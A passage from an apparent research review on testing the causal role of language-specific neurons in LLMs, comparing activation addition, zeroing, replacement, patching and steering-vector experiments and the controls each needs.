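The researcher could then have both edited models read the same German questions followed by human-written Japanese answers. The unedited model would read the same answers after Japanese versions of the questions, which provides natural activations for comparison. Using human-written answers keeps a broken answer from one of the edited models from distorting the result. Three measurements would cover most of what "preserve" can mean:

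- Distance from natural activations in the layers after the edit. Grant and colleagues suggest several measures, such as finding the natural states nearest to an edited one, working out the directions in which they vary, and measuring how far the edited state lies outside those directions. Two separate sets of natural Japanese text would show how much distance is normal.
- Perplexity on the human-written answers.
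- Retained meaning, measured as the share of the model's own answers that are both correct and in Japanese.

Even at equal forcing rates, addition and replacement may change the neurons' average activation by different amounts. A further version of replacement could fix each neuron at its average activation under addition, so that the two edits differ only in whether the activation varies. If addition still did better, the variation would be the likely reason. If the two did equally well, the size of the change in average activation would better explain the results of Gurgurov and colleagues.

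Another version could give each token the activation that the neuron had under addition at another token chosen at random. This keeps the mean and spread but removes the information about the current token. If this worked as well as ordinary addition, later layers would depend on the neuron's activation varying, but not on how that variation relates to the text.

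## What these edits show about a neuron's causal role

Gurgurov and colleagues describe language arithmetic as a way to "test the causal role of language-specific neurons". For the Japanese neurons, a causal role could mean any of three things:

- The neurons are necessary, so the model can't answer in Japanese without them.
- They are sufficient, so raising their activations makes the model answer in Japanese when it otherwise wouldn't.
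- The model normally uses them, so they are part of the reason why it answers a Japanese question in Japanese.

### Which edit tests which claim

Removing neurons tests whether they are necessary. A researcher could zero the Japanese neurons, ask questions in Japanese and count how many answers are still in Japanese. If the rate fell from 98% to 20%, the model needed these neurons to give most of its Japanese answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits this kind of conclusion to the texts in the test, because other parts of the model might compensate on different texts.

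Adding to neurons' activations tests whether those neurons are sufficient to make the model answer in a target language, such as Japanese. The test must use questions that the model would not otherwise answer in that language. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding to the target-language neurons alone forced at most 43% of answers into the target language, so the neurons were sufficient in some cases but not in most.

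If editing neurons produces a behaviour, they are sufficient for it only in a weak sense, because the rest of the model keeps running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires the behaviour to occur when only the component being tested is active. Language-specific neurons could hardly meet it, since they need attention and the earlier layers to supply their input.

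Language arithmetic zeroes the German neurons and raises the Japanese ones at the same time, so either change could cause a Japanese answer. Four runs would separate their effects: no edit, zeroing alone, addition alone, and both together. In the language-forcing test, Gurgurov and colleagues compared addition alone with both together, but did not test zeroing alone. Their results therefore don't show how often the model needs its German neurons to answer a German question in German.

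Neither addition nor removal shows what the model normally uses. Suppose a neuron has an activation of zero on every text, and its output vector happens to favour Japanese words. Adding 5 to its activation might make the model write Japanese, although the neuron has never contributed to a Japanese answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that steering can act on activations that, like this one, are the same for every input. LAPE avoids this extreme case by selecting neurons that are often active in some language. But a neuron can be active on Japanese text and still have little influence on which language the model writes in.

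Removal can also miss neurons that the model uses, because redundant neurons can compensate. Similarly, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that finding one set of components sufficient to change a behaviour doesn't rule out other sets that would work just as well.

Activation patching would be a better test of what these neurons do in normal runs. A researcher could copy the Japanese neurons' activations at the end of a Japanese question into the run on the German version, then copy the same neurons' activations from the German run into the Japanese one. If the first edit moves the answer towards Japanese and the second moves it away, the normal differences in these neurons' activations carry some of the information about language.

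Two experiments come fairly close to testing how the model normally uses these neurons, because both set activations to the neurons' ordinary average levels. In one, replacing activations with their target-language means forced up to 33% of answers into that language without any zeroing. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* did the reverse, replacing activations with their means on other languages, which lowered accuracy mainly in the neurons' own language. Together, these results are better evidence of normal use than addition is, but they can't show that the model relies on these neurons more than on others.

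### Why removing a neuron may have no effect

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested necessity and sufficiency separately on feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They used ten million prompts to find groups of neurons that often influence the same predictions, then edited these groups at the last token of new prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes words that start with a vowel more likely to follow "an".

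They measured each edit's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited next-token probabilities, which is zero when nothing changes. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. They then zeroed all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers, keeping the six and four others that matter for many kinds of prompt. The median divergence was 0.053. The six neurons are therefore sufficient in a stronger sense than the language-forcing tests can establish, although attention and the other layers were still running.

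Shilov and colleagues next removed members of the group one by one on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in these layers still zeroed.

| Members of the group removed | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Two of the most important | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The six neurons are necessary only as a group, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

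(Groups like these may not be typical of the model. They explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.)

The same problem can affect whole sets of language-specific neurons. If LAPE finds only some of the neurons that favour English, the others may be enough to keep the model writing English. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives redundancy as a reason to test sparse autoencoder features by steering them rather than removing them, because an added signal can have a visible effect even when other features carry the same information. But it acknowledges that steering takes activations outside their usual distribution.

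Le and Li define language neurons partly by necessity, selecting them by how much they contribute to the model's predictions in a language. Removing these neurons hurt the model's performance mainly in the intended language, but also in others.

### Switching off one language after another

In another test, Gurgurov and colleagues only switched neurons off. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of 70 English questions from the Vicuna chatbot's evaluation set, and switched off the neurons of one widely used language after another. The model began answering in other languages, which they call "fallbacks".

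| Neurons switched off | Languages the model moved to |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and, in a few cases, Russian |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

(In the original wording, "in a few cases" might apply to Spanish and French as well as Russian. If so, most answers stayed in English after the first step.)

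Some answers remained in English, Spanish or French even after the neurons for those languages were turned off. Gurgurov and colleagues see this as a sign that the model has a strong preference for these languages. They interpret the order in which the model falls back on other languages as its internal ranking of languages. Mistral-Nemo showed a similar pattern with a slightly different order.

Gurgurov and colleagues "switched off" the English neurons by setting them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, because setting them to zero "does not produce the required effects". The result is therefore weaker evidence that these neurons are necessary for writing English than it first appears.

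Only setting the selected English neurons' activations to zero tested whether those neurons were necessary. The result counts against necessity, because the model did not switch away from English in the way the researchers wanted. They report no rates for this test, so zeroing may still have had a smaller effect.

Setting an activation to −1 removes the neuron's contribution and then adds a new one in the opposite direction:

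$$-1 \cdot u_j w_j = a_j u_j w_j \;-\; a_j u_j w_j \;-\; u_j w_j$$

The second term on the right cancels the neuron's original contribution, and the third is the extra push. If the neuron's activation was 0.8 and the edit sets it to −1, removal accounts for 0.8 of the total change of 1.8, and the push for 1.0. If the edit sets it to −2.5, the push makes up about three quarters of the change. Such an edit mostly steers the model away from English, so it shows that the neurons can be used to suppress English, but not that the model needs them to produce it.

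The push is also larger than any the neurons could produce themselves. If the edit is made at the output of the activation function (SiLU), whose minimum is about −0.28, −1 is 3.6 times as far below zero as the activation can naturally go, and −2.5 is 9 times as far. (If Gurgurov and colleagues edited the product $a_j u_j$ instead, this limit doesn't apply, because $u_j$ can be large or negative.)

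Language-specific neurons may still matter for English even though setting them to zero failed. Depending on the cut-off, LAPE selects only 61 to 151 English neurons in Llama, at most 0.03% of the total, and it misses neurons whose activations on English are typically negative. In the language-forcing test, zeroing also raised the success rate of addition by 12 points. The source-language neurons therefore seem to contribute to the choice of language without being essential to it.

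The sequence of fallbacks could also depend on which neurons the languages share. French shares many neurons with Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so switching off the French neurons also makes the model less likely to use those languages. Russian shares few neurons with languages in Latin script, which could be why it came next. By the last step, two of the three remaining languages were Thai and Vietnamese, which had no selected neurons of their own to switch off because they were not among the 21 languages for which neurons were selected.

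Researchers could test whether the ranking comes from the model itself by translating the same answers into several languages and measuring the probability the unedited model assigns to each translation. They would need to correct for differences in answer length. If the fallbacks reflect the unedited model's probabilities, Russian should come soon after English and French.

### Steering without recreating the model's own state

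When adding to activations makes a model answer in Japanese, the edit might recreate the state the model is in when it answers in Japanese without the edit, or it might produce the same words in some other way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents a test to distinguish these two cases, using edits to the residual stream.

They began with a task where they knew what each step should be. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to take a starting state and a list of moves and write down the state after every move. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they added the difference between the mean activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 directions, and left the written token unchanged.

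If the model uses the edited activations as the current state, it should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the result changed to match. The edit had therefore changed a value that the model went on to use, rather than just pushing the model towards a fixed answer.

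This edit is a form of residual-stream DiffMean, so adding a difference of means can change a state that the model uses. But models trained only on the final answers did no better than chance after the same edit. Whether the edit works this way depends on both what the model has learned and how the researcher calculates the vector.

Shih and colleagues then tested two tasks with less artificial content. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had ten worked examples followed by a new word. In the correct version, the examples paired words with the right answers, such as "dog" with "perro". The shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong words.

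They built a steering vector by averaging the outputs of influential attention heads (three in Qwen, one in Llama) over 45 correct prompts. The vector is a plain mean, not a difference of means. They added it at the last token of shuffled prompts and measured how much the correct answer's log-probability rose relative to a wrong answer's. For comparison, they copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one, which gave the correct answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows each edit's average effect as a fraction of the effect of this copying.

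| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activations at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the steering vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
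| Another task's vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the model's own activation at one layer had almost no effect, while the steering vector at that layer produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect. But the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled to the length of that typical difference, they also had almost no effect.

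The steering vector can't have worked by recreating the natural activation at this layer, because that activation doesn't produce the behaviour there. Many different changes to the activations can make the same word more likely, and a large enough vector can produce a change that would never occur in the model without intervention. In Llama, enlarging the natural change to the same size as the vector didn't help, so the vector wasn't an exaggerated version of that change either.

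Shih and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. They edited only the last token, at an early layer, while the earlier tokens still contained the shuffled examples. Later layers could use those examples again and undo the copied activation's effect. The model may also represent the task at other tokens or form it in later layers. They also tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

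### How far this applies to neuron edits

Edits to language-specific neurons are much closer in size to natural changes in activation. The example neuron from earlier sections has a mean activation of 0.2 on a German question and 0.8 on Japanese text, a natural change of 0.6. Language arithmetic adds 0.8, about 1.3 times that change, and replacement with the Japanese mean raises the activation by 0.6 on average. Replacement still forced up to a third of answers, so these neurons have some effect even at ordinary activation levels.

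This doesn't contradict the result from Shih and colleagues, because the neuron edits act at every token and in many layers. In that respect, they are more like copying activations at all remaining layers, which worked very well, than copying them at only one layer. Many small edits can also add up to an unusual state even if each neuron stays close to its normal range.

The neurons may still act mainly by directly making Japanese words more likely. Most of them are in late layers, so few layers remain to process their output. A researcher could test this by recording the change the edit makes to each layer's output, then leaving the neurons unedited and adding the sum of these changes only after the last layer. If this forced Japanese just as often, computation in later layers would not be needed to explain the result.

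A stricter test, modeled on changing the next move, would tell the model to begin with "1" if it is going to answer in German and "2" if in Japanese. If raising the Japanese neurons' activations changes a language state that the model uses, the first character should change from "1" to "2". Swapping the two digits in the instructions should reverse the change. If the neurons only make Japanese words more likely, the digit should stay the same, since it is neither German nor Japanese. The test would need a model that reliably follows such instructions without any edit.

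### Effects that change with strength

In the language-forcing test, Gurgurov and colleagues tried only one strength, adding each neuron's full mean activation. A neuron's effect at one strength can be a poor guide to its effect at others.

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) measured this in Llama-3.2-3B as it translated English words into French. Their "neurons" are single values in the outputs of attention heads, not feed-forward neurons. They used the slope of the output at the unedited activations to estimate which values would help most. They then took some of the top 16 and added to each one different multiples of the difference between its mean with worked examples and its mean without them.

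The score of the correct word did not rise in a straight line, and some of the top-ranked neurons lowered it. When Ernst and colleagues edited two neurons in different layers, the best edit strength differed between the two, and their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects.

Multiplication inside the model is one reason the effects of two edits may not add up. Suppose an activation of 1 feeds two paths, and the model multiplies their values to get 1 × 1 = 1. Adding 1 to the activation changes both paths and gives 2 × 2 = 4, a gain of 3. Adding 1 to only one path gives 2 × 1 = 2, a gain of 1. Making both additions gives 3 × 2 = 6, a gain of 5, although the separate gains sum to 4. A transformer has many such multiplications, for example in attention and in the gate of a feed-forward layer.

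For a feed-forward neuron, the immediate contribution $a_j u_j w_j$ changes linearly with $a_j$, but later layers make the effect on the output nonlinear. If the model already gives English a very high probability, a small change in an English neuron may have no visible effect, while a larger one could change the output language. Mistral-Nemo might be an example, since a value of −2 failed and −2.5 succeeded.

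Testing an edit at only one strength can't show that a neuron has no effect. The effect of zeroing a neuron also doesn't predict the effect of raising its activation, because the two edits move it to different parts of the curve relating its activation to the output. When adding to hundreds of neurons produces Japanese, some of them may be making Japanese less likely.

Ernst and colleagues built a method that chooses which neurons to edit and how strongly to edit each one, refining both choices together over repeated rounds. On six tasks where the answer is not in the prompt, editing 64 neurons gave average accuracies of 86% to 89% in three models. Scaling the neurons with the highest estimated effects by one common factor gave 53% to 72%.

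The method searches for any set that produces the behaviour, so its success shows that the set is sufficient but not that the model normally uses it. Sets of 64 or more neurons also worked when Ernst and colleagues restricted them to a single layer. So quite different sets of neurons can be sufficient for the same task, and they can't all be the one mechanism the model normally uses.

### Controls for a causal claim

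A causal claim about language-specific neurons needs at least four controls. The most common is to make the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Tang and colleagues used this control when zeroing neurons, as did *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), which found that zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect in three models. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) repeated the control with five random draws, which also shows how much the result varies from draw to draw.

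| Control | What it helps rule out | Language studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| The same edit to random neurons | Any edit to this many neurons has the same effect | Tang and colleagues, Le and Li, *Isolating Culture Neurons* and *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence* for removal; Sundar and colleagues for replacement |
| Several strengths | The result appears only at one strength | *CLaS-Bench* and Zwirner and colleagues, for vectors in the residual stream |
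| Both raising and removing | The neurons can produce the behaviour but the model doesn't need them, or the reverse | Tang and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* |
| Unrelated behaviours | The edit damages the model in general | Tang and colleagues, Le and Li, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, using other languages |

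Gurgurov and colleagues report no control with random neurons. This matters less for language forcing because the different target languages act as controls for each other. General damage could stop a model from writing German, but it is unlikely to make the model write good Japanese when the researchers raise the activations of Japanese neurons and good Korean when they raise those of Korean neurons.

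The missing control matters much more for the fallbacks, where success partly means that the model stops writing English. Setting any 151 neurons to −1 might disturb the model enough to cause this. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the change depends on choosing English neurons.

When random neurons serve as a control for language-specific ones, the size of the edit has to match as well as the number of neurons. LAPE selects neurons that are often active, while most random neurons are inactive on most tokens. Zeroing changes an activation of 0.8 by 0.8 but one of −0.05 by only 0.05. This could account for some of the difference between the effects of zeroing language-specific and random neurons. A fairer control would use neurons from the same layers that are about as active on the same text but not specific to its language.

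A steering vector can beat a random direction of the same size without being specific to its task. In the past-tense test by Shih and colleagues, the steering vector scored 0.544 and a random direction 0.175, but a vector for a different task scored 0.665. For language-specific neurons, the equivalent of this different-task control is an equally large edit to neurons specific to something else, such as computer code or legal text.

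Testing other languages is a good first check for unrelated damage, but languages share neurons, so an effect on French after editing the Spanish neurons is hard to interpret. Short programs or arithmetic written in digits would give a clearer check. Gurgurov and colleagues tested adding to activations on question answering and translation but did not run the full edit with zeroing on either task, and both tasks depend heavily on language.
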